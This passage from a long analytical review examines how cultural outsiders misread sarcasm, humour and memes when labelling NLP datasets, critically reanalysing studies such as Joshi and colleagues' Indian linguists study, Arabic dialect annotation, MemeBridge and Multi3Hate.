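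The speaker's rating settles the first case if we want to know what the speaker meant. The second case is harder because no reader could have found the sarcasm in those words. The speaker may have had a private joke in mind or misused the scale, and a model trained on that label can learn little from it except noise. The intended audience is a better standard here because it limits the right label to what a reader with the relevant background could infer. Jang and Frassinelli found that observers tended to disagree with speakers when the speaker's sarcasm did not match the speaker's annoyance, as in the reply about the Malaysian meal, where the speaker reported little annoyance.

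### Opinions and rules

Dataset builders can decide in advance whether they want their annotators' opinions. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls annotation descriptive if the builders invite annotators to give their own views, and prescriptive if the builders ask them all to apply one rule. A researcher who studies what people find hateful wants opinions, while a social media company that enforces a content policy wants the rule applied. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets do neither properly, so their labels represent no clear range of views and no consistent rule.

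In their experiment, 60 annotators labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. One group of 20 said whether they personally felt that each tweet was hateful, and agreed 73.9% of the time on average. A second group applied detailed guidelines and agreed 93.7% of the time. A third group decided whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech, using only a short definition, and agreed 72.5% of the time, so the definition evidently did not increase agreement.

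For jokes, even detailed rules solve only part of the problem. The annotator in Manila can faithfully follow a clear instruction, such as "Label a tweet sarcastic if the writer means the opposite of what it says", and still mislabel the tweet about Accrington. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that descriptive annotation has a different weakness. If no answer counts as correct, nobody can tell from the labels alone whether a disagreement reflects different beliefs or somebody's mistake.

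### Is a misunderstanding a perspective?

Perspectivism is the view that researchers should keep annotators' disagreements and model them instead of reducing them to one gold label. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (2021) argues for this partly as a way to give a voice to people with minority views. Some perspectivists train models on the full distribution of annotators' labels.

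Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* that the average label may be wrong when an annotator who disagrees with it belongs to the community concerned and knows more about the context than the others. That annotator would still look biased in the statistical sense. The argument applies directly to jokes. One person from Accrington among five annotators would lose the vote on the weather tweet, but a dataset that keeps all five labels at least preserves the correct one.

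It also preserves the other four, which raises an objection, because not knowing who a tweet is about is not a perspective. One of the English texts in the 2022 comparison says that Scotland's figure of 5,000 Covid cases is partly due to a backlog, "But of course Sturgeon doesn't mention this". Nicola Sturgeon led the Scottish government at the time. Most of the annotators took the remark as sarcastic, but the author had not meant it that way. To judge it, a reader needs to know who Sturgeon is and whether she had in fact mentioned the backlog. Someone who has never heard of her is guessing rather than offering a rival view of the tweet, and would probably say so if asked.

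Perspectivists are aware of the problem. Fleisig and colleagues write that annotators are not "equally well-informed or culturally grounded" for every task, and that keeping all opinions conflicts with removing noise. They suggest including control items on which no reasonable person would disagree. These items catch careless workers, but an attentive annotator from outside the culture would pass them. Xu and Jurgens (2026) survey more than 110 papers in *Beyond Consensus* and concede that the disagreement in existing datasets may mix perspective with confusion and fatigue.

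Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, tries to separate disagreements that better data or instructions can resolve from those that are irreducible because they stem from who the annotators are. She recommends a single label for factual tasks and the full range of labels for evaluative ones such as tone, and warns that keeping the full range for a factual task can mean modelling noise as if it were perspective. "Is this sarcastic?" could belong to either category, because it sounds like a question about tone but has a factual answer if we take it to be about the author's intent.

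For Sirotkina, irreducible disagreement follows social lines such as party, race or gender, but ignorance does too. People in Mexico, for example, are less likely than people in Germany to understand the Cologne meme. A statistical test can show that two groups label differently, but not whether they differ in values or in knowledge.

### Supplying the missing fact

A practical way to distinguish a comprehension error from a difference of judgement is to give the annotator the missing fact, word or convention and ask again. If the label changes, the original was a comprehension error. If annotators still disagree once they all understand the item, they differ in judgement. The annotator in Manila would probably switch to "sarcastic" on learning that Accrington is known for its rain. Some of the Mexican annotators might relabel the meme as hate speech after learning about Cologne, and others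 might not. Only those who kept their original label would be disagreeing with the Germans about what counts as hateful.

The three students in the irony study by Wallace and colleagues took something like this test whenever they asked for context, since they had to answer both before and after seeing it. They changed 489 of 1,948 answers, or 25%. But people also change their answers without learning anything. Xu and Jurgens cite research on four labelling tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time. A proper test therefore needs a control group that sees the item twice with no new fact, so that only changes beyond that group's rate count. Wallace and colleagues had no such group, but their students withdrew about half of their initial "ironic" labels and only 9% of their "unironic" ones. The students also became more confident, which suggests that the context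 taught them something.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, let annotators find their own errors. Four people read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, giving a reason for each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's reasons, without names, and judged whether each made sense. They no longer stood by 221 of their own 1,933 explained labels, and the researchers report self-identified errors in 37.6% of the pairs. Removing those labels raised Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, from 0.35 to 0.50. The average pair still had 1.5 different labels that at least one annotator would defend, so the original disagreement included both mistakes and real variation. The study did not involve jokes, and reading other people's reasons can sway annotators as well as inform them.

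For jokes, the added fact must not give away the answer. Annotators can fairly be told that "Accrington gets a lot of rain", but not that "people round here say this as a joke". The contexts that GPT-4 wrote for GoEmotions comments gave away the answer in this way. Some of the knowledge outsiders lack also won't fit into a sentence. Someone who has never seen friendly mock aggression may need dozens of examples before "\*aggressively tells friend I love them\*" sounds warm. If a one-line explanation doesn't change their label, they may not have understood yet.

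### Getting a joke and liking it

This test is hard to apply to funniness, because people can get a joke without enjoying it. Researchers on failed humour treat the two as separate. *Triggers of Failure Specific to Humor* describes hearers who know that a remark is meant to be funny and understand its words, but still don't get it. It lists failures of appreciation separately. For *Failed humor* (2010), six advanced non-native speakers of English kept diaries about their experiences with humour for eight weeks. The data suggested that they failed in much the same ways as native speakers, but more often. One of them didn't hear what a man said, but saw from his face that it was meant to be funny and smiled.

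Suppose two annotators give "Hi dying, I'm dad!" 1 out of 5 for funniness. One has never heard a dad joke, while the other has heard this one many times. The scores alone don't show this difference. If we explain the routine to the newcomer, they may agree that the comment is a joke, which corrects a comprehension error, but still give it 1. This second score is a judgement of how funny the joke is, and annotators who know the genre aren't entitled to overrule it.

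Explaining a joke also tends to spoil it. A newcomer may give a low score partly because the joke was explained, so the score doesn't show how funny they would have found it after growing up with others like it. It is safer to ask separately whether the writer was joking and how funny the reader finds the text, and to use the missing fact to correct only the first answer.

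## How often do outsiders misread sarcasm?

Researchers need insiders and outsiders to label the same texts to measure how often outsiders misread sarcasm. Joshi, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2016) did this in *How Do Cultural Differences Impact the Quality of Sarcasm Annotation?*, and describe their study as the first of its kind. They took two datasets of American texts that Americans had already labelled and asked two Indian linguists to relabel every text.

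In the first dataset, American annotators had marked 506 of 2,278 tweets (22%) as sarcastic. In the second, crowd workers with American internet addresses had marked 742 of 5,854 discussion forum posts (13%) as sarcastic.

The two linguists were women over 50 with more than 8,000 hours' experience of annotating English texts. They knew American culture mainly from international news. They worked in sessions of 50 texts, could pause, and looked up jargon in a dictionary and slang on Urban Dictionary. Few crowd workers take that much trouble, so the linguists should have misread sarcasm less often than most outsiders.

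### Two linguists and 8,132 American texts

| Kappa between | Tweets | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| The two linguists | 0.686 | 0.700 |
| First linguist and American labels | 0.524 | 0.569 |
| Second linguist and American labels | 0.508 | 0.288 |
| The American annotators | 0.81 | not reported |

On both datasets, the linguists agreed with each other more than with the Americans. Culture probably doesn't explain the whole drop in agreement on the tweets, from 0.81 to about 0.51. The 0.81 comes from one team working on one project, and newcomers of any nationality would probably have agreed with that team less.

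*BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how well insiders agree with each other about sarcasm. For each of Australian, Indian and British English, one native speaker labelled a set of reviews and Reddit comments, and a second relabelled 50 of them. The kappas for sarcasm were 0.47 for Australian, 0.51 for Indian and 0.63 for British English. The samples are tiny and the texts are different, but two Australians reading Australian English agreed no better than the Indian linguists did with the Americans about American tweets.

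The two linguists tended to disagree with the Americans on the same items. Joshi and colleagues don't discuss this overlap, but it can be calculated from the percentages behind the kappas. Each linguist disagreed with the American label on about 20% of the tweets, and they disagreed with each other on 14%. Since there are two possible labels, both linguists must have disagreed with the American label on about (20 + 20 − 14) / 2 = 13% of the tweets. If their disagreements had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 4%. On the forum posts the overlap is about 10%, which includes nearly all of the first linguist's disagreements with the Americans.

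Two people who lack the same knowledge would produce this pattern, but so would two careful readers if the American label were wrong. We can't tell which happened because, as Oprea and Magdy point out, the datasets don't record what the writers meant. The study therefore measures disagreement with the American labels rather than errors.

### Missed sarcasm and imagined sarcasm

Joshi and colleagues also report how often each linguist agreed with the Americans on each kind of text.

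| Agreement with the American label | "Sarcastic" texts | "Not sarcastic" texts |
|---|---|---|
| First linguist, tweets | 84.8% | 77.7% |
| Second linguist, tweets | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| First linguist, posts | 67.2% | 93.0% |
| Second linguist, posts | 40.9% | 89.5% |

The linguists mistook non-sarcastic tweets for sarcasm much more often than they missed sarcasm. Based on the percentages, they missed about 77 and 105 of the 506 sarcastic tweets, but saw sarcasm in roughly 395 and 350 of the 1,772 that the Americans had labelled as not sarcastic. They marked 36% and 33% of all tweets as sarcastic, and about half of those labels contradicted the American ones.

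The two linguists missed far more on the forum posts, where the first overlooked about a third of the sarcastic posts and the second nearly 60%. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the sarcasm in a long post may be confined to a short passage. Even here, false alarms outnumbered misses (roughly 358 to 243 for the first linguist and 537 to 438 for the second), because non-sarcastic posts outnumbered sarcastic ones by almost seven to one.

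The linguists said they had become suspicious of every sentence, although most of the texts were not sarcastic. For example, they hesitated over "I have the worlds best neighbors!", which could be sincere. Insiders can also differ in how suspicious they are. For *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a dataset in the West African language Yoruba, three native speakers labelled the same texts. One marked 31% as sarcastic, another 41% and the third 46%. When questioned afterwards, all three recognised the same signs of sarcasm but wanted different amounts of evidence. Their spread of 15 percentage points is slightly larger than the gap between the Indian linguists and the Americans. With only two linguists, we can't say how much of their extra suspicion came from being Indian.

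Missing knowledge is easier to see in individual texts. The writer of one forum post was "sure that Terri Schiavo was fully aware" of what President Bush and the religious right had done for her. The linguists had to look up Schiavo, a Florida woman in a persistent vegetative state whose feeding tube became the subject of a national political fight in 2005. They were also unsure about the question "So how are those gun free zones working out for you?" because they knew too little about the American argument over such zones.

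Another writer responded to the news that Carlton Cole and Andy Carroll would lead West Ham's attack with "Going to be some free flowing football this season then". Readers need to know that both are big strikers, better suited to long, high passes, to recognise the sarcasm. The linguists had not heard of either player. But West Ham is an English club, so the American annotators may have been outsiders here too.

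The linguists labelled "Suns out and I'm working,#yay" as not sarcastic because they weren't sure that a sunny day is pleasant, given the temperatures in India. They also took "Love going to work and being sent home after two hours" at face value. Joshi and colleagues explain that the linguists hadn't considered that the writer might have a long commute or have been fired. This example of a cultural gap is less convincing, since India has long commutes too.

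After seeing an unfamiliar word a few times, the linguists could often understand it, and then had to check the labels they had already given. Joshi and colleagues recommend annotation tools that let people correct earlier labels.

### A difference that was not significant

Joshi and colleagues then tested whether training on the linguists' labels would produce a worse sarcasm detector. They trained a simple classifier, based only on the words in each text, on the American labels and then on each linguist's labels, and scored it each time against the American labels. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen sarcastic text above a randomly chosen non-sarcastic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

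On the tweets, classifiers trained on American labels had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.771 for those trained on Indian labels, averaged over the two linguists. On the posts, the figures were 0.734 and 0.669. Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 were also lower with Indian labels on both datasets. The drop was not statistically significant on either dataset (p = 0.221 for the tweets and 0.480 for the posts), and Joshi and colleagues conclude that the linguists' difficulties did not significantly harm classification.

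A p-value of 0.221 means that if the source of the labels made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 22% of the time. This is weak evidence that the gap is real, but it does not show that the gap is zero or that the labels are interchangeable.

The test was also too small to rule out a serious loss. Joshi and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and testing on each in turn, so each run of the classifier produced only five scores. They don't name their significance test. If it was an ordinary t-test comparing five AUC scores with five, the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about 0.03 to a loss of about 0.12 for the tweets, and from a gain of about 0.14 to a loss of about 0.27 for the posts. A loss of 0.12 on the tweets would remove more than a third of the classifier's advantage over guessing. To show that the labels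 are interchangeable, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a loss they could tolerate, say 0.02, and collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

The classifier was also weak. When trained on American labels, it was right on 83.9% of the forum posts, while always answering "not sarcastic" would have been right on 87.3%. Even a large difference in label quality might not show up in the results of such a weak classifier.

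Joshi and colleagues also tried to predict which texts the linguists and the Americans would label differently. If this worked, a project could send only those texts to American annotators and save money on the rest. Their predictor used the words in a text, their parts of speech and any names. It reached an AUC of 0.56 on the tweets and 0.59 on the posts. These values are close to chance, though Joshi and colleagues call them high and the prediction effective. The predictor's accuracy was 67% on the tweets and 76% on the posts, while predicting agreement every time would have achieved about 80% and 87%.

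### Outsiders within Arabic

People can also be outsiders to texts in their own language. Arabic speakers share Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and books, but their everyday dialects differ so much that speakers of one may not understand whole sentences in another. In *The Effect of Arabic Dialect Familiarity on Data Annotation*, Abu Farha and Magdy (2022) analysed how well speakers of different dialects labelled 1,400 Arabic texts, 200 of them sarcastic. These are the author-labelled texts from the 2022 comparison of people and models, and each author had also named the dialect of the text.

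Of the 22 annotators, 11 spoke Egyptian Arabic, six Levantine, four Maghrebi (the Arabic of north-west Africa) and one Gulf Arabic. The table shows their F1 scores for sarcasm, and its column headings give the number of sarcastic texts in each variety.

| Annotators | All texts (200) | Egyptian (131) | Levantine (22) | Gulf (10) | Maghrebi (21) | Standard (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
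| Levantine | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 |
| Gulf | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Maghrebi | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.31 |

Abu Farha and Magdy conclude that annotators tend to do better on their own dialect or on dialects they know, and they advise researchers to hire native speakers. The advice is sensible, but these scores give it little support. Native speakers are not clearly ahead on any dialect. Levantine speakers did better than Egyptians on Egyptian texts, and Egyptians did slightly better than Levantine speakers on Levantine ones. (We can compare scores within a column but not between columns, because F1 depends on the share of texts that are sarcastic.)

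The best evidence of a dialect effect comes from the Gulf texts, on which Egyptian and Maghrebi speakers scored 0.27 and 0.22, compared with about 0.4 for the others. But only 10 of those texts were sarcastic, and there was only one Gulf speaker. The overall range from 0.48 to 0.58 may mostly reflect a few good readers among the six Levantine speakers.

Familiarity with a dialect also had uneven effects. Maghrebi speakers who said they knew Gulf Arabic did better on Gulf texts than those who didn't (0.46 against 0.17), but those who said they knew Levantine did worse on Levantine texts (0.29 against 0.41). Abu Farha and Magdy suspect that some annotators guessed, or knew a dialect better than they thought.

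Annotators often misidentified the dialect they were reading. Egyptian speakers labelled more than half of the texts in each of the other four varieties as Egyptian. On texts that were Egyptian, they scored 0.63 for sarcasm when they had identified the dialect correctly and 0.33 when they had not. Some of that difference may come from texts that any reader would find hard to understand. Still, annotators who don't realise that a text is in another dialect won't think to pass it on to someone else.

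Keleg, Magdy and Goldwater (2024) studied many more texts in *Estimating the Level of Dialectness Predicts Interannotator Agreement in Multi-dialect Arabic Datasets*. They used 15 sets of Arabic labels, three of them for sarcasm, and had a model score how far each text departed from Standard Arabic. They then checked how often all of a text's annotators gave it the same label. In 8 of the 12 sets where annotators didn't have to identify the dialect, agreement fell as the texts became more dialectal.

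The fall was most consistent for texts whose majority label was negative, such as "not sarcastic" or "not offensive". Keleg and colleagues suggest that a reader has to understand the whole text to choose such a label, while a single insult can be enough to identify a text as offensive. This fits the Indian linguists' difficulty with non-sarcastic tweets. The fall is only indirect evidence about outsiders, though, because Keleg and colleagues didn't know which dialects the annotators spoke, and annotators can agree on a wrong label.

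### Country, age and native language

Oprea and Magdy (2020) used tweets whose writers had labelled them as sarcastic or not. The writers were British women and American men, all aged 25 to 34, and each group supplied 120 tweets, 30 of them sarcastic. Some readers matched the writer in age, gender and country and were native speakers of English. Others differed in one of these respects, and a further group differed in all three of age, gender and country. Three readers of each kind judged each tweet.

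| Readers | F1, British women's tweets | F1, American men's tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Same background as the author | 0.640 | 0.484 |
| Older (over 45) | 0.548 | 0.523 |
| Other gender | 0.642 | 0.548 |
| Other country (UK or US) | 0.606 | 0.476 |
| Fluent but not native in English | 0.549 | 0.430 |
| Different age, gender and country | 0.526 | 0.404 |

Changing only the country made no significant difference for either group of authors. The paper's abstract still lists country as an influential variable, and Abu Farha and Magdy repeat this to support their own advice. Since Britain and the United States are culturally close, the result doesn't show whether nationality would matter for an Indian reading American tweets.

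Older British women understood the British women's tweets less well than younger British women did, even when they could look at the author's Twitter profile and surrounding tweets. But older American men understood the young men's tweets at least as well as younger American men did. An annotator from the author's country can therefore still be an outsider by generation, though not in every case.

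Non-native speakers had lower F1 scores for both groups of authors because they more often saw sarcasm where the author had intended none. They recognised about as much of the actual sarcasm as the matched readers did (62% compared with 63% for the British tweets, and 54% compared with 51% for the American ones). We can recover the number of false alarms from the published scores. Matched readers called a non-sarcastic British tweet sarcastic in 31 of 270 judgements (11%), and non-native readers did so in 58 (21%). For the American tweets, matched readers did so in 54 (20%) and non-native readers in 89 (33%).

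The Indian linguists had the same tendency on tweets, so it probably isn't just a quirk of two people. With the extra context, native and non-native readers no longer differed significantly. But Oprea and Magdy don't report which countries the non-native readers came from, so we can't separate the effects of language and culture.

Other non-native readers have made the opposite mistake and missed sarcasm. In *Error Analysis of NLP Models and Non-Native Speakers of English Identifying Sarcasm*, Cakebread-Andrews, Ha and colleagues (2024) showed 300 Reddit comments, half of them sarcastic according to their authors, to 39 volunteers, three-quarters of whom were Japanese. Each volunteer judged 30 comments. They recognised 43% of the sarcastic comments when they saw the comment alone and 45% when they also saw the preceding discussion. They correctly identified 65% and 56% of the non-sarcastic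 comments, respectively. Overall, they were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

The volunteers missed so much sarcasm partly because they had to choose "not sarcastic" when unsure. Joshi and colleagues mention no such rule. Instructions like this can affect whether outsiders appear to miss sarcasm or to see it where there is none.

The volunteers also differed greatly from the intended audience. Sixty per cent had never heard of Reddit, and about a quarter rated their own English as weak or worse. All the volunteers who saw "Nah stay away from Oregon, that place is terrible" got it wrong. A local who likes Oregon presumably wrote it to keep newcomers out, but nothing in the wording shows this. The volunteers tended to see sarcasm in comments about politics and miss it in comments about everyday subjects such as IKEA furniture. Since no native speakers took the same test, we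 don't know how many of these errors insiders would have made too. Some labels may also be wrong, because commenters may not have bothered to mark sarcasm they considered obvious.

### How large is the difference?

The best estimate of how much worse outsiders do at labelling sarcasm comes from Oprea and Magdy, who compared outsiders' and insiders' labels with the author's own. Being a non-native speaker lowered F1 by 0.05 to 0.09, and differing from the author in age, gender and country lowered it by 0.08 to 0.11. The smaller drop in each range, for the American men's tweets, was not statistically significant. These drops are smaller than the errors insiders make anyway. Young British women missed 37% of the sarcasm in tweets by other young British women.

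Studies with invented scenarios also suggest a small average effect. Du and colleagues found a significant gap between American and Chinese readers of about a quarter of a point on an eight-point scale, for example 4.93 against 4.66 for sarcastic praise. Zhu and Filik found no significant gap when British and Chinese participants read in their own languages. Such scenarios are an easier test than tweets because they describe the situation, which a tweet leaves out.

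Larger and newer projects have not yet made the estimate much more precise. The irony corpus MultiPICo (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025) has 18,778 exchanges and 506 annotators, but it records whether readers perceived irony, not whether writers intended it. *First and Second Language Learner's Understanding and Production of Online Sarcasm* (Li, 2026), a University of Bristol study in which people judge whether tweets are sarcastic, was still recruiting participants in June 2026. The most useful replication of Joshi and colleagues' study would have dozens of annotators from each country and texts labelled by their authors.

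A small average effect can hide a complete failure on some texts. Suppose that one sarcastic text in ten depends on a reference like Terri Schiavo, and that outsiders miss every one of these. If they miss 37% of the rest, the same rate as the young British women, their overall miss rate is 0.9 × 37 + 0.1 × 100, or about 43%, which is only six percentage points higher. The studies comparing insiders with outsiders don't count how many of their texts depend on such references, so we can't apply their averages to a forum about American politics, for example, where these references may be far more common.

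## How often do outsiders misread memes?

Memes probably depend on references like the one to Terri Schiavo more than ordinary sarcasm does, so outsiders might misread them more often. In *MemeCULT-1K*, Dipto, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,000 South Asian memes in Bengali, Hindi and English by what a reader needs to understand them. They judged that 33.9% require cultural knowledge and 17.1% require the reader to recognise a particular person or thing. Both figures may be too low for outsiders. They also found that 51% of the memes refer to something national rather than international, and people who know the region may not notice how often they rely on facts that outsiders don't know. The team also excluded political memes, which tend to need a lot of background.

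Some outsiders will understand a meme that requires cultural knowledge, because they know the reference or guess it. Researchers therefore have to show outsiders the memes to find out how often they misread them.

### American memes, Chinese readers

Zhu and colleagues did this with the 621 American memes in MemeBridge. The Americans who supplied the memes had explained each one and predicted how foreigners might misread it. Four other Americans then labelled each meme's sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and its emotions (one or more of sarcastic, humorous, motivational and offensive). Their combined answers became the gold labels.

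Next, 63 Chinese participants read the memes, with two participants per meme. They labelled sentiment and emotion in the same way and chose which of three explanations they thought was right. One was the American explanation, and another was based on the misreading that the Americans had predicted. GPT-4 wrote the third after being told to play a Chinese viewer who knew little about American culture.

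| Task | Chinese participants' accuracy | Random guessing | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the explanation | 58.8% | 33% | – |
| Sentiment | 45.0% | 33% | at least 46% ("neutral") |
| Emotion | 48.9% | 12% | at least 57% ("humorous") |

Matching these labels is a poor test of understanding, so we should be cautious about treating the very low scores as evidence of a cultural gap, as Zhu and colleagues do. The last column, calculated from the published label counts, shows that always ticking "neutral" without looking at the memes would have matched the American sentiment labels slightly more often than the participants did. Always ticking "humorous" would have beaten them on emotion by a clear margin. The participants surely understood more than someone who never looked at the memes.

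The Americans themselves hardly agreed on sentiment. On average, 66.2% of the four people who labelled a meme chose its most common label. With three labels to choose from, this figure cannot fall below 50%, because at least two of the four must choose the same one. If all four answered at random, it would average about 59%. When a Chinese participant disagreed with the gold label, that label may therefore have been close to random.

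The emotion score has a different problem. An answer counted as correct only if it included every emotion in the gold label, and 181 of the 621 memes (29%) had two or three. The participants didn't know this rule and ticked only one emotion in 74.5% of their answers. If those answers were spread evenly over the memes, about 22% of all answers would count as wrong however well the participant had understood the joke.

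### Choosing the right explanation

The explanation test comes closer to measuring comprehension. The participants chose a wrong explanation 41% of the time, and some of their correct answers must have been lucky guesses. If they guessed at random among the three options whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it for only about 38% of the memes. This estimate is crude because people who half understand a meme can often rule out one option.

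No American group took the test, so we don't know how many questions Americans would have got right. Four Americans rated each explanation for clarity, but that is a different task. Zhu and colleagues also don't report checking whether Americans would reject the option GPT-4 wrote. Most memes allow more than one sensible reading, so some of the "misreadings" may have been defensible. Giving the same questions to a few dozen Americans would have shown how many of the errors were due to the questions.

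The comparison between kinds of meme is also less clear than it seems. If the participants made errors because they lacked American cultural knowledge, they should have done worse on the memes that GPT-4o classed as requiring it.

| Accuracy of Chinese participants | Memes needing cultural knowledge | Memes needing general knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the explanation | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| Sentiment | 43.5% | 53.0% |
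| Emotion | 47.8% | 55.6% |

They did worse on sentiment, where the difference was statistically significant, and on emotion, where it was borderline. On the explanation test they did slightly better on the cultural memes, but not significantly. Zhu and colleagues conclude that cultural barriers are the more likely cause of the misunderstandings, which is plausible but rests on the two weaker tests, sentiment and emotion.

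The odd result has at least two possible causes. First, a multiple-choice question can supply the fact a reader is missing. Someone who has never heard of the "Gonna Tell My Kids" format may recognise what is going on once an option describes it, but an annotator who sees only the meme gets no such help. Second, the wording may have given some answers away. When GPT-4 tidied up the American explanations, it was told to begin those that depended on American culture with "In the US, this meme". If the wrong options began differently, an observant participant could have learned to spot the right one.

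The participants weren't typical crowd workers either. The team recruited them through university mailing lists and social media groups for Chinese international communities, so many probably lived abroad or had studied there. Crowd workers in China with less exposure to American life might well do worse. The team didn't test Americans on Chinese memes.

### What insiders miss

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) did test insiders in *MemeBench*, though on different memes. Their collection of 1,253 Chinese and English memes leans towards anime, comics and games. One shows an official from ancient China holding an Oscar. To get the joke that his grief was a fine piece of acting, readers have to recognise him as the strategist Zhuge Liang and know the story in which he mourns Zhou Yu.

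One annotator had written a reference explanation for every meme. Two other people, both bilingual and familiar with online meme culture, then explained 150 of the memes without seeing the references, and a fourth person compared the results. The explanations seriously conflicted for only three memes, or 2%. For another 15%, they agreed on the basic reading but differed in some details.

Wang and colleagues also scored the two readers' answers against a checklist for a complete explanation. The answers described the image fully 97% of the time and gave all the background knowledge 90% of the time, and 83% met every requirement. So these insiders seldom got a meme wrong, but they sometimes left something out.

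Insiders scored 83% when explaining memes from scratch, while MemeBridge's outsiders scored 58.8% on the easier task of choosing one of three explanations. This suggests that the gap is real, but we can't tell its size from these scores. The two groups saw different memes, and there were only two insiders, whom the team had picked for knowing this kind of material. The team had also kept only memes whose meaning someone could state explicitly.

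A person can be new to a meme without being an outsider to its culture. In *AVMeme Exam*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people multiple-choice questions about well-known internet sounds and videos, and describe the participants as "robust" even on clips they had not seen before. One clip shows a wizard on a bridge shouting "You shall not pass!" at a monster. A viewer who has never seen the film can tell that he is refusing to let something through, and can probably guess from that how people use the clip. The Oscar meme, by contrast, contains nothing that would point a viewer to Zhou Yu's funeral.

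Some misreadings would also disappear if people saw where a meme was posted. *Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (Xing, Chai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that most datasets would label as normal but that attacks people over their health when read with the accompanying post. MemeBridge's participants saw each meme on its own, so some of their errors may come from a lack of context rather than a lack of cultural knowledge.

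### Can insiders predict the misreadings?

If Americans could foresee what foreigners would get wrong, a project could warn its annotators in advance, but the MemeBridge results are discouraging. Chinese participants chose the misreading that Americans had predicted in 17.1% of their answers and GPT-4's in 24.0%. When they made a mistake, they therefore picked the Americans' version about 42% of the time, less often than if they had chosen between the two wrong options at random.

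Zhu and colleagues infer that the cultural gap runs in both directions, with Americans struggling to imagine how Chinese readers see their memes. But the comparison with GPT-4 was not quite fair to the Americans. Their instructions asked how "someone from another culture" might misinterpret the meme, and their example was about non-US viewers in general, while GPT-4 was told to think of a Chinese viewer. An American who imagined a reader in Brazil or France may have predicted that reader's interpretation well.

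The participants also never described the memes in their own words. Their choices show which of the two wrong answers they were offered was more tempting, but another misreading may have been more common than either. Free-text answers would be more useful for labelling, because they could reveal that readers lacked a fact nobody on the project had thought of.

### One meme, five countries

For Multi3Hate, Bui and colleagues asked annotators whether 300 memes were hate speech, a question with no author's answer to check against. The memes came from an English-language website, and native speakers corrected the translated captions. The 445 annotators came from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. At least five people in each country judged every meme, and the majority decided that country's label.

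On average, two countries gave the same label to 74% of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often, on 78%, and the United States and India least often, on 67%. All five countries agreed on only 44%. The majority label was hate speech for 51% of the memes among American annotators and 63% among Chinese annotators.

Any two small groups will differ on some memes, so Bui and colleagues measured a baseline by repeatedly drawing pairs of groups at random from the annotators of all five countries. These mixed groups agreed on 79% of the memes. Compared with this baseline, separating people by country lowered agreement by about five percentage points on average, and by 12 points for the United States and India. For three pairs of countries, all including Germany, agreement did not differ significantly from that of the random groups.

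The team had also chosen the memes to be fairly contentious. Two people labelled each candidate in a trial round, and the final selection was 40% hate speech, 40% not hate speech, and 20% memes on which the two had disagreed. So the agreement rates don't measure how often countries would differ over the memes people see on an ordinary day.

Topic mattered as much as country. Average agreement between countries was 78% for memes about religion but 61% for the 19 memes about transgender people. American and Chinese majorities agreed on only 8 of those 19 (42%). Gaps in annotators' knowledge probably don't explain much of this disagreement, since attitudes towards transgender people differ between the two countries.

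### Misread, or judged differently?

To find out why the American and Indian labels differed, Bui and colleagues recruited seven people who spoke both Hindi and English and who had been born in one of the countries but lived in the other. These reviewers looked at the memes the two groups had disagreed on and wrote down why they thought the labels differed. The researchers then sorted the reasons into themes.

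| Reason for the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity about minority groups, social norms and values | 53.6% |
| History and politics, stereotypes unknown in the other country | 31% |
| Ambiguous memes | 10.3% |
| Translation errors | 5.2% |

Most of the labels in the largest group seem to reflect differences of judgement. One reviewer wrote that Indians accept a father's right to discipline his children, and so would find one meme insulting to the father. Another pointed out that a meme can seem to mock immigrants or people of colour in the United States but not in India, where brown people aren't a marginalised group. Explaining the caption more carefully would probably not have changed many of those labels.

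Comprehension errors are more likely in the second group. One meme used a stereotype about Asians that is offensive in the United States but that, according to a reviewer, doesn't exist in India. An Indian annotator who doesn't know the stereotype can't recognize the insult, and might relabel the meme after learning about it. Disagreements rooted in history can come from either missing knowledge or different judgments. A reviewer traced one to the Cold War, which made it more acceptable for Americans to condemn Chinese communism as wholly evil. Indian annotators may know this history well and still judge the meme differently.

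If we count the whole second group as possible comprehension errors, they account for 31% of the disagreements. Annotators from different countries disagreed on a third of the memes, so outsiders may have misread roughly one meme in ten. The true figure could be lower, because some of these disagreements were surely about values, or higher, because annotators from two countries can agree on a label even when one group has misunderstood the meme.

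The reviewers were also explaining other people's labels, and nobody gave the original annotators the missing fact and asked them again. Those annotators could have answered "I don't know", but this option helps only when people realise they are missing something, and someone who misses the point of the Cologne meme has no reason to feel unsure.

Multi3Hate provides less evidence about jokes. Two English speakers checked every caption for wordplay, and the team kept only those that both considered free of it, because puns are hard to translate. This was sensible for a study of hate speech, but it removed many of the memes that outsiders would be most likely to misunderstand. A meme built on "the greyhound stopped to get a hare cut" would have been excluded. Annotators also didn't have to say whether anyone was joking, so they could correctly label a meme as "non-hate speech" without knowing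 why it was funny.

### Humour or sarcasm?

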